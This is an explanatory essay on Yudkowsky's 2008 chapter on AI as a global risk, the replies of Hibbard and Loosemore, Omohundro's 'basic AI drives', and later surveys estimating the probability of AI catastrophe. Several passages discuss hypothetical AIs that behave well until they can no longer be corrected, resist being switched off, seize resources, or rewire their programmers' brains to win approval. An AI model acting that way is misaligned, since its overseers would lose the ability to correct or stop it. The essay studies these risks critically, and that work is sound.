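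Yudkowsky wrote two of the 22 chapters. One covered cognitive biases that distort people's judgement of global risks. The other was Yudkowsky (2008), *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, which he had drafted by August 2006. The title reflects his view that AI could also be the best protection against other dangers.

### A risk without statistics

Yudkowsky gave no probability for an AI catastrophe because AI lacks the kinds of evidence available for some other risks. Astronomers can estimate the yearly chance of an asteroid impact from past impacts, and a precise, well-confirmed theory may show that the chance of a proposed physics disaster is negligible. Yudkowsky thought the lack of statistics made the AI risk "more worrisome, not less". Participants at an Oxford conference in July 2008 did give probabilities in an informal survey.

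Yudkowsky reasoned that few people would knowingly press a button that destroys the world, but people might press it if they were confident that it did something else. Many biases also get worse when information is sparse, so people are especially likely to be confident and wrong about a subject without statistics.

Ignorance doesn't make a disaster likely, but it does make a very small probability hard to defend. Suppose, with invented figures, that you are 90% sure the risk is one in 10,000, and you allow a 10% chance that you have misjudged the problem and the risk is really one in 10. Your overall estimate is:

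0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.01

That is about a hundred times the figure you thought most likely, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that you are mistaken. The argument won't persuade someone who sees no reason to take the one-in-ten figure seriously, so Yudkowsky also needed arguments about how AI might go wrong.

### Why intuition fails

He began with biology. If an adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one independently of the others, only one animal in 1,024 (2¹⁰) will have the whole adaptation. A gene that works only in combination with others gives little advantage until the others are common, so complex adaptations have to be nearly universal within a species. People everywhere therefore have much the same emotions and show them with the same facial expressions.

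This makes it easy to predict other people by imagining yourself in their place. The habit is so automatic that people extend it to things that aren't human. Yudkowsky cites an experiment by Barrett and Keil (1996) in which people who firmly believed that God could attend to many events at once retold stories about God as if he dealt with one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth. They also described it in strongly human terms, though less so than the first group described God.

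Someone corrected for assuming that other minds share human tastes may make the same mistake again in another form. Old science-fiction magazines had covers on which a giant insect-like alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. If told that such an alien would prefer other insects, the artist might reply that it will discover that soft skin is nicer and re-engineer itself to like it. But an alien that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change. Yudkowsky saw the same mistake in arguments that any intelligent machine would eventually share human values.

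Yudkowsky pictured all possible minds as a huge map, with humanity as a tiny circle in one corner. He thought two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. Knowing that a machine is an "AI" therefore gives you very little information about its goals.

### The 30-ton bridge

If intuition is no guide, no other general method of prediction can take its place in every case. A theorem of computer science implies that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it performs even a simple task such as multiplication. Engineers can still make chips that multiply reliably, because they choose designs they understand.

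Yudkowsky compared this with building a bridge for 30-ton vehicles. A civil engineer needs one design that she can show will carry the load, and doesn't need to know whether an arbitrary heap of steel would carry it. She can also allow a safety margin instead of calculating the exact breaking point. Some early researchers expected a neural network, a program made of many simple units whose connections are adjusted during training, to become "intelligent" once trained. Yudkowsky compared them to alchemists, who could not explain why their ingredients should turn lead into gold rather than gold into lead. He feared that researchers would assemble a powerful AI from techniques that happened to work, and expect it to be friendly for equally vague reasons.

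The theorem is about all possible programs, so it doesn't rule out learning a great deal about a particular program by testing it. Modern AI falls between his two cases. Nobody writes out its goals line by line, but its developers can watch what it does and retrain it. How much confidence this justifies depends on how closely the tests resemble the conditions in which people will use the system.

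### From what a machine can do to what it will do

Yudkowsky used the term "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that a machine would do something because it could. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The simplest case for alarm, that a superintelligence could kill everyone and therefore will, relies on the same mistake, as does the hope that AI will cure diseases because it can.

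Yudkowsky argued that being able to change its goals would not give an AI a reason to change them. He was answering people who thought Friendly AI was impossible because an AI could rewrite any restriction in its code. As an analogy, he said he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people live.

An AI might still change its goals by accident when it modifies its own code. Chip engineers check designs with 155 million transistors by guiding a computer through a formal proof, and a simple program verifies every step. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might verify changes to its code in a similar way.

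The chapter also contains a historical analogy for a sudden rise in intelligence. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago gradually drew a control rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite, until each fission caused slightly more than one other on average. Yudkowsky contrasted an AI in which each improvement leads to 0.9994 further improvements with one in which it leads to 1.0006. In the first case, a single improvement eventually produces a limited total, counting itself:

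1 / (1 − 0.9994) ≈ 1,667

In the second case the expected total has no limit. The analogy shows how steady progress could produce an abrupt jump, something Good's argument did not show. It doesn't show that AI has such a threshold, and the factor would fall if each improvement made the next one harder to find.

If there is a threshold, the first AI to cross it might decide the outcome for everyone. Someone would then have to get Friendly AI right in one place, at the first attempt. Yudkowsky planned for this case because he thought a plan made for slow progress would fail disastrously if progress were fast, while planning for fast progress would do little harm if it were slow.

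### Technical and philosophical failure

The chapter divides failed attempts at Friendly AI into two overlapping categories. In a technical failure, the AI doesn't work the way its builders think it does. In a philosophical failure, its builders have tried to build the wrong thing, so it wouldn't help anyone even if they succeeded.

Yudkowsky illustrated philosophical failure with communism. Many early communists were idealists who expected people to become happier and work fewer hours, and they could not yet learn from the Soviet Union's example. If one of them had programmed an AI to bring about communism, the AI would have had no reason to stop when the results were bad. An AI programmed to make people's lives better could have examined the evidence and tried something else. In the vocabulary of 2001, the communist programmer has mistaken a subgoal for a supergoal. The programmers of a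 good chess program, by contrast, tell it to search for winning moves and don't choose the moves themselves.

Yudkowsky's example of technical failure is a story about the US Army. Researchers had 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half of each set, and it sorted the other half perfectly. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. It had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny days, because all the photographs of tanks were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days.

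The story may well be untrue. Yudkowsky warned that he could find no first-hand report, and *Detecting Tanks* quotes a version from 1992 that already calls it a "legend". The computer scientist Edward Fredkin has said the story came from him. He recalled hearing a talk in Los Angeles about a network that detected tanks, where the picture with tanks was the sunny one, and remarking from the audience that the network might only have learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. If Fredkin is right, the story began as a guess about what might have gone wrong. The problem it illustrates is real, since a program can pass every test and still fail in the outside world if the tests share an accidental feature that the outside world lacks.

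Yudkowsky then returned to Hibbard's rule about happiness, which he had criticised in 2003, and explained in more detail how it might fail. He used the version in a 2001 article by Hibbard, in which simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and designers would build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values.

A network that learns to recognize smiles from photographs of smiling and frowning people might also count a microscopic picture of a smiley face as a smile. Nobody would find out while an AI seeking smiles was weak, because it could only get them by doing things that pleased people. A superintelligence with its own nanotechnology could make smiley faces far more easily, and might cover the galaxy with them. The AI would behave well throughout its development and go wrong when its programmers could no longer correct it.

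Yudkowsky answered the common objection that such an AI would know what its programmers meant. He replied that nobody hands the AI its code to review and return if it finds a mistake, because "the code *is* the AI". He thought it would be a major technical challenge to write a real version of the "Do What I Mean" (DWIM) instruction that programmers joke about. For instance, an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might alter their brains until they were satisfied.

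### Magical categories

In the blog post *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) explained why examples alone can't settle what counts as a smile. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. A category such as "smile" divides all of these into yes and no, so the number of possible categories is 2 raised to the power 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

In the much smaller case of a two-by-two image with binary pixels, there are 16 possible images and 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible categories. If you label ten of the images, each of the other six could still be a yes or a no, so 2⁶ = 64 categories fit your labels perfectly. For any unlabelled image, 32 of those categories give yes and 32 give no, so you have no reason from the labels alone to prefer either answer.

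A program that learns from examples therefore has to prefer some categories to others before it sees any data, a preference researchers call its inductive bias. Its success depends on how it learns as well as on the examples it sees. The huge numbers don't mean that it will choose badly, because children face the same arithmetic and still learn what a smile is.

Yudkowsky thought this was especially hard for categories whose boundaries depend on what people value. He gave the example of Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose life support was bitterly disputed. A machine could study any number of people from ancient Greece, living and dead, without learning whether switching off her life support would be murder, because nobody there had faced that question. The meaning of "good" depends on many such judgements, including some that people have yet to make. He used the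 term "magical category" for a short word like this when someone expects it to supply everything the AI needs.

He added that even a perfect definition of a human smile would not fix Hibbard's plan, because the AI could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. That would be closer to a philosophical failure, since the program would recognise smiles exactly as its builders intended.

A reader's comment under the post raised a different worry, that an AI which understood its situation would please its programmers mainly to stop them from interfering until it could do without them, because it would gain very little from the few smiles it could get that way. This is close to the Nightmare Scenario of 2001, in which an AI conceals its fault, and it doesn't require the AI to misunderstand anything.

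### Omohundro's drives

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, reached a similar conclusion from economics. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), a paper for a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence, he argued that advanced AIs of almost any design would share certain drives, meaning tendencies that appear "unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript of his presentation there, he explains these drives using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

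The robot would want to improve itself, because a better algorithm would help it in every future game. Before changing its code, it would want to work out exactly what its goals were, so that later versions kept them. It would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, since it couldn't play chess while off. It would also want more computers and energy, and its goal would give it no reason to care whom it hurt to get them.

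The argument starts from the idea that inconsistent preferences lead to avoidable losses. Omohundro imagined someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. If each journey costs $100, this person can spend $300 and end up back where they started. A system that avoids all such losses must act as if it were maximising expected utility, which means weighting the value of each outcome by its probability. Omohundro expected self-improving AIs to find and remove their own inconsistencies, including ones that no competitor had yet exploited.

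Such an AI would normally protect its utility function, the part that determines how much it values each outcome. Omohundro allowed three exceptions:

- It might have a strange function that rewards it for changing the function.
- It might delete a part that takes up a lot of storage and that it never expects to use.
- It might add a desire for costly revenge and show this to its rivals, so that they believe its threats.

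The last exception, from Carl Shulman, complicates Yudkowsky's 2001 claim that an AI would almost certainly not give itself an instinct to retaliate. Yudkowsky had considered only the time that such an instinct would save, not its value as a threat that others could see.

Omohundro largely agreed with Yudkowsky's earlier view that a machine will wirehead, or tamper with its counter, only if the counter itself is its goal.

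Omohundro's position is compatible with Yudkowsky's chapter, although his chess robot looks very different from anything in it. Yudkowsky told readers not to make claims about all possible minds, while Omohundro made a claim about nearly all of them. But Omohundro was describing what AIs would do to reach their goals, and he left open what those goals would be. His drives are a more general account of what Yudkowsky had called convergent subgoals.

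But the consistency argument doesn't determine what an AI values. A robot that also wanted to shut down whenever someone asked could be just as consistent as one that wanted only to win. Omohundro accepted that designers could counteract the drives, though he thought crude methods would fail. For example, a robot made to feel sick at the idea of changing its own code might build another machine to run the improved code.

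### What changed after 2001

Between the two works, Yudkowsky made a table of the ways Friendly AI could fail, which *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* describes as "humorous but frightening". In the chapter, he replaced his long list of named failures with two broad categories and left out nearly all his designs.

| Subject | *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) | The chapter (2008) |
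|---|---|---|
| Failures | Wireheading, subgoal stomp, non-malicious mistakes and others | Technical and philosophical failure |
| Remedies | Programmer affirmations, injunctions, external reference semantics, causal validity semantics | Formal checking of self-modification, only in outline |
| Warning signs | Many harmless errors before a serious one | Good behaviour until correction is impossible |
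| Trained and evolved programs | Harder to make Friendly if people evolve an AI | Existing neural networks and evolutionary methods basically unsuitable |
| Regulation | Opposed | Of doubtful benefit, though he would not fight limits on supercomputers |

Some of these omissions may only reflect a lack of space. The chapter is 38 pages long, and Yudkowsky complained to Hibbard in a June 2006 email that he had no room to discuss anything in detail. The emails are better evidence than the omissions that he had lost confidence in his remedies. He called *Creating Friendly AI* "a legitimate example of what not to do". When Hibbard suggested that he must still believe some of it, Yudkowsky could not think of any positive proposal in it that he would call correct, except perhaps a section that rederived a standard result about the value of information. He still stood by some of his criticisms of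 other methods, and remarked that it is much easier to say what is wrong than what is right.

In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that if an AI could fully understand the judgements people make about friendliness, there might be "no need for design compromises". By 2006 he was stressing that an AI could understand those judgements and still not act on them. He did not conclude that Friendly AI was impossible, and thought it more likely that the problem could be solved but nobody would get round to it in time.

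### Hibbard's reply

Yudkowsky asked for comments on the draft, and Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected to its treatment of him. He had proposed reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to behave in ways that earn it rewards. Many different algorithms fit this general framework, and Hibbard had never recommended a simple neural network like the one in the tank story. He also found the smiley-face example contradictory because it assumes an AI clever enough to take control of the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny drawing from a human face.

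Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as people want. Any computer can tell that two photographs differ by comparing their pixels, but the pixels don't show which photograph is the good example, so the AI has to get that from somewhere else. He argued that a neural network the size of a planet could still learn to detect clouds if given the same photographs. The network would look foolish only to someone who already knew that the researchers wanted tanks.

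Hibbard answered that people agree very widely about what a human being is, and that an intelligent machine would learn to classify as they do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. In 2004 he had already changed his proposal so that the AI would keep learning what happiness is from people's agreement, instead of having a fixed idea of it from the start. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem from happiness to agreement, because the AI might now fill space with tiny speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!"

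Hibbard was right that Yudkowsky had not shown that every form of reinforcement learning must fail. Yudkowsky admitted as much when he said that his view rested on a different model of intelligence, which he had no time to explain. But Hibbard's answer works only if the machine's rewards depend on what people really think, and designers can reward only what the machine's sensors detect. Greater intelligence would help the machine understand the difference between the two, but would not make it prefer real agreement. Hibbard thought nobody could prove that an AI would stay friendly forever, so he did not claim certainty for his design and considered "more likely" about the best anyone could do.

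### Loosemore's objection

Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) put the charge of contradiction more strongly. The title refers to an AI that is supposed to make people happy and decides to put everyone on a drip of a pleasure-inducing chemical. Loosemore argued that a superintelligence would know its reasoning can go wrong, and that its programmers' protests would be excellent evidence that it had. To carry on regardless, it would have to treat its conclusions as beyond question, an assumption he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He thought no intelligent system could both hold this doctrine and know of its own fallibility.

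Loosemore blamed the scenarios on a particular picture of AI, in which a system reasons with explicit statements and tries to maximise a single number. He preferred systems in which many small elements adjust to one another and goals depend on a great deal of context. He noted that people, of whom there were about seven billion, were general intelligences of this second kind, while nobody had built one of the first. If anyone did, he expected it to notice the contradiction and redesign itself as the second kind. He thought this also refuted Omohundro's argument about AI drives.

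His argument holds for an AI whose goal is to do what its programmers intended, because their protest is evidence that it has made a mistake. If its goal is to produce the chemical effect, it can learn something true about the programmers from the protest, but the protest isn't evidence that the drip will fail to produce that effect. The AI could know that it is fallible, check its reasoning carefully and still reach the same decision.

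Loosemore's criticism of the brain-rewiring example is stronger. Yudkowsky had agreed that an AI could contain code that compares its plans with its programmers' intentions, but he worried that it might alter their brains to make them approve. Loosemore asked why an AI that must check before acting would rewire anyone's brain before checking. The answer depends on how the designers write the rule. If the AI has to maximise approval, changing the programmers is one way to get more of it. If it needs their consent before it acts, it can't change them without asking first. The second rule is safer, but the designers still have to define "action" and "consent" and make sure the AI can't get consent by deception.

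In a later post, *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, Loosemore complained that his opponents always evaded his argument by changing the example to an AI controlled by reinforcement learning. The complaint was fair in debates over hand-written goals, but it has less force now that developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. These models fit neither of his two kinds neatly, because they are networks of small elements without clear individual meanings, like the systems he preferred, but their training maximises a number.

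### Language models and human values

When Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing in 2006, no program could sensibly discuss what people mean by happiness. By 2023, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could do so easily. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, thought this should change people's minds about part of the problem. He argued that researchers at Yudkowsky's institute had expected it to be hard to produce a function that people could use to find out how good or bad an outcome is. He did not claim they had expected AIs never to understand human values. GPT-4 came close to providing such a function, because anyone could describe an outcome to it and get roughly an ordinary person's judgement.

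Language models matter for *Magical Categories* because a designer no longer has to capture "good" with a few hundred labelled pictures. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing about what people want and why, and the designer can refer to all of it by having another program query the model.

Barnett's critics replied that a usable description of human values doesn't make an AI act on them. They also thought he had misunderstood the smile example, which they took to be a simple case of a general problem. A goal that works well when an AI pursues it weakly may fail when the AI pursues it with great power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a language model wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. If an AI considers ten harmful plans, the chance that any will pass is only about 0.1%. If it searches through a million, about 100 will pass, and the AI may choose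 one of them because it scores higher than every honest plan.

They also disagreed about how surprising GPT-4 was. One critic recalled predicting a year or two earlier that language models would find ethical questions no harder than others, so GPT-4's answers had not changed his mind. A defender of Barnett replied that the comparison should be with 2007, and that anyone who expected this by 2021 had already changed their mind. Another participant thought the two sides meant different things by "human values". GPT-4 can report what people say they value, but Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition concerns what they would want if they knew more and thought longer, and nobody can check a model's answers about that.

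Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, went further and argued that GPT-4's behaviour is also evidence about what it cares about. GPT-4 might only be predicting moral judgements, or lying about its motives, but he found it more plausible that good behaviour generalises to new situations as other learned abilities do. He accepted that this doesn't prove AIs smarter than people will be easy to align. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) supports him by arguing that people acquire their values through a fairly simple process, much like the training of neural networks.

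Models have become far more capable since 2008, and a current one could surely predict that people would object to an AI dismantling the solar system to finish a proof. This makes it much harder to believe in 2026 than it was in 2008 that an AI might destroy the world because it misunderstood a word. Current models' good behaviour is weaker evidence about what an AI would do once nobody could correct it, because people have only observed that behaviour while developers could still retrain the models.

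## 2008 onward: estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe

Yudkowsky gave no probability for an AI catastrophe in his 2008 chapter, but participants at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford did so that year. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported an informal survey taken at the conference, which ran from 17 to 20 July. They asked participants for their best guess at the chance of each kind of disaster before 2100. Forecasters, AI researchers and company heads have since published many more such estimates, and people still disagree about how useful they are.

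### The Oxford survey

These are the median answers:

| Disaster before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
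| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction from any cause | | | 19% |

Superintelligent AI tied with nanotechnology weapons as the most likely cause of extinction. Bostrom had ranked it fourth in 2002, two places below nuclear war. The 5% estimate covers only deaths, so it leaves out a machine that takes over and lets people live. It also accounts for the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence by 2100.

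The respondents had all chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, and Sandberg and Bostrom did not report how many people responded. They left out blank answers, although some people may have left a blank to mean zero. If nine people answer 1%, 2% and so on up to 9%, for example, the median is 5%. Counting four blanks as zeros would lower it to 3%. Sandberg and Bostrom also warned of unpacking bias, the tendency to judge something more likely when a question spells out the ways it could happen. They advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

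If the eight dangers were independent, the chance of escaping all of them would be:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997 ≈ 0.836

That leaves a 16% chance of extinction, compared with the 19% that participants gave for the total. The two figures don't have to match, because the dangers overlap and the list is incomplete. A nuclear war is also a war, and counting it only once lowers the 16% slightly. Participants suggested additions such as a totalitarian world government and ecological collapse.

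The medians for separate dangers needn't add up to the median total, even if the list of dangers is complete. Suppose three people each give a different danger a 30% probability and the other two zero. Every danger then has a median of zero, but the median total is 30%. The gap in the survey therefore doesn't measure the unlisted dangers or show that anyone was inconsistent.

The AI row is odd because it gives extinction the same probability as a disaster that kills at least a billion people. Extinction can't be the more likely of the two, since it would also kill a billion people, but it could be less likely. Read literally, the figures mean participants thought that a superintelligence that killed a billion people would certainly kill the rest, and that half of the AI disasters with at least a million dead would end in extinction. The share of million-death disasters that would end in extinction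 is one in 30 for nuclear war and one in 1,200 for natural pandemics.

This fits Yudkowsky's picture of a machine that nobody can stop once it is powerful enough to do great harm, and it suggests that a medium-sized disaster that would serve as a warning is unlikely. But the literal reading is probably too strong, because the medians may come from different people and round answers hide small differences.

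### How the 19% travelled

In the notes to his 2013 paper, Bostrom described the survey as an informal poll of "mainly academic experts" and cautioned that they might not represent experts in general. In the main text he wrote that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century were "fairly typical among those who have examined the issue". The only other figure in the note comes from the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. It assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year in order to calculate a discount rate. Over a century this comes to:

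1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Of the two figures behind the "typical" range, one came from a conference poll and the other was a modelling assumption. Both covered only extinction, which is narrower than existential risk.

The 19% then spread further. *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a question on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), used a figure of about 10%, or a range of 5–19%. It drew on the 2008 survey, the Stern Review, a 2016 report that cited both, and a 2018 *Vox* article that gave the chance of complete extinction this century as 5 to 19 percent. Its author could not tell where the 5% came from. At least two of the four sources were repeating the 2008 survey, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a consensus than it looks. The warning to take the survey's results with a grain of salt had mostly been dropped.

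### Ord's one in ten and Carlsmith's premises

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known set of estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and the chance of one caused by "unaligned" AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, at one in ten. He gave engineered pandemics about one in 30 and nuclear war one in 1,000. Ord said he meant the numbers to convey the right order of magnitude, and in estimating the total he assumed that people would come to take the dangers more seriously.

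Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, broke the AI question into steps. Hadshar, who compared published estimates in an article written with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists his first four premises. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

- By 2070, people will be able to build and afford AI systems that plan and act strategically: 65%.
- They will have strong incentives to build and use them: 80%.
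- Building ones that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that do but look attractive anyway: 40%.
- Some systems in use will seek power on a scale that does, say, more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 13.5%

Carlsmith put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 5%, so he gave such an incident a bit more than a one-in-three chance of becoming one. The failure catalogue bears on the third premise, which depends on how hard it is to give a machine the right goals. Readers who disagree with him about that difficulty can change the 40% and recalculate. But all four numbers are judgements, and adding ten percentage points to each almost doubles their product, to 25%.

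### The 2022 tournament

Ordinary forecasting tournaments improve people's judgement by giving them feedback on their accuracy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this works badly for existential risk, where feedback is slow and good short-term indicators are hard to find. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament meant to address this problem. It recruited 80 experts on various dangers and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two. Participants forecast alone, then argued in teams and revised their answers.

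Nobody can pay a forecaster in 2022 for being right about 2100, so the institute rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. It also offered prizes for good written explanations. The AI questions were more precise than those in the Oxford survey. Catastrophe meant that AI would cause the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Hadshar gives these medians:

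| Forecast | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' 3% estimate for extinction is close to the 5% from Oxford. They did not expect every AI catastrophe to cause human extinction, since their extinction estimate is a quarter of their catastrophe estimate. For the superforecasters, the fraction is less than a fifth.

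The superforecasters and AI experts stayed far apart. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few people changed their minds despite months of discussion and money for persuading others. They disagreed partly about when artificial general intelligence (AI cheap and able enough to replace human labour fully) would arrive, but mostly about what it would do. After the tournament, the organisers asked people to suppose that it had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%.

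Participants who predicted other people's answers well tended to give lower risk estimates. However, the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and many of them may already have known one another's views, so the result doesn't establish that the best forecasters were the least worried. Only five AI experts were in the top fifth of their group.

The experts were an unusual sample too. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and half of the experts dropped out before the end. In a separate survey of the public, people's estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude when the institute asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. A drop of that size would turn 5% into one in 20 million. One of the institute's employees thought experts and superforecasters would be less affected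 by the format, but nobody had tested them.

By mid-2025 the organisers could check 38 of the 172 questions. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute reported that both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

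These results make the superforecasters' low estimates harder to rely on, since they thought extinction more likely if powerful AI came sooner. But the results don't establish that the experts' 3% is right. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and individuals in both did no better than a formula that extended existing trends. Accuracy on the short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about extinction. On a question that is still open, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom will declare by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%.

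### Asking AI researchers

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of AI experts in 2012 and 2013. Respondents put the chance that superintelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three, though those answers cover much more than extinction. A later survey of AI researchers separated the two answers, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives its medians as 10% for a bad outcome and 5% for one "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)".

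*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest surveys of this kind. In 2023, some researchers answered a general question about how likely advances in AI were to wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. Others answered a version about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same result, or a version with a 100-year limit. A separate question covered how good or bad machines that outperform people at every task would be in the long run.

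| Question | 2022: answers, median, mean | 2023: answers, median, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 149, 5%, 15.7% | 1,321, 5%, 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI | 162, 10%, 20.5% | 661, 10%, 19.4% |
| Within 100 years | Not asked | 655, 5%, 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact | 559, 5%, 14% | 2,704, 5%, 9% |

The second row is a reason not to take the numbers literally. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general, yet it received the higher estimate. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But the groups in 2023 were large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, and the result looks like the unpacking bias that Sandberg and Bostrom had warned about. Wording also had a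 large effect on dates. Researchers put an even chance of human-level machines 17 years away when the question gave a probability and asked for a year, but 34 years away when it gave a year and asked for a probability.

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers, so a writer can truthfully report either 5% or 16%. The figure also depends on which year's survey the writer cites. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, opens with the 2022 finding that 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. In 2023, the same question received almost five times as many answers, and the share was 38%. In fairness to Yudkowsky and Soares, the share was between 41% and 51% on the questions that asked directly about extinction or disempowerment.

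Researchers' answers may also depend on how well they know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with them were the least concerned. This may be because the arguments are convincing, or because people who are already worried are more likely to read them.

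Estimates depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard. The question was nearly the same as in the 2023 survey, but it included a parenthesis about "unimpeded" progress and offered a choice of ranges. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' median. Neither the people who attend an event on AI and extinction nor those who travelled to Oxford in 2008 are typical.

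### Numbers in the news

People in the field now call their personal estimate of this probability "p(doom)". In September 2026, CBS News reported one from inside a leading AI company in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Slashdot's story of almost the same title (2026), which quotes the BBC, names the researcher as Evan Hubinger and gives the period as the next decade. Later that week, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, who warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" but gave no number.

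Published lists of these estimates combine answers to different questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Christiano at 46%, alongside estimates like Ord's from other people, and warns that people use "doom" for different outcomes. Christiano's 46%, given in 2023, was the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most people would die in that period at 20%.

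Very high figures are especially inconsistent between sources. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* gives computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99%, *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives it as 99.9%, and Scribner (2026), *Here's how AI could kill us all*, gives it as 99.99%. The chance of survival is a hundred times smaller at 99.99% than at 99%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yudkowsky at over 95%. His website rejects a claim that he is 99.999% sure, calling that "an insane degree of confidence".

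Scribner also charts a survey of 272 experts by MIT and the University of Queensland, who gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030. The tournament's AI experts had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%. Some of the difference may reflect progress since 2022, but the newer survey also counted harms such as false information, so "catastrophic" can hardly have meant the death of a tenth of humanity. In November 2026, Sandle reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems (*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, 2026).

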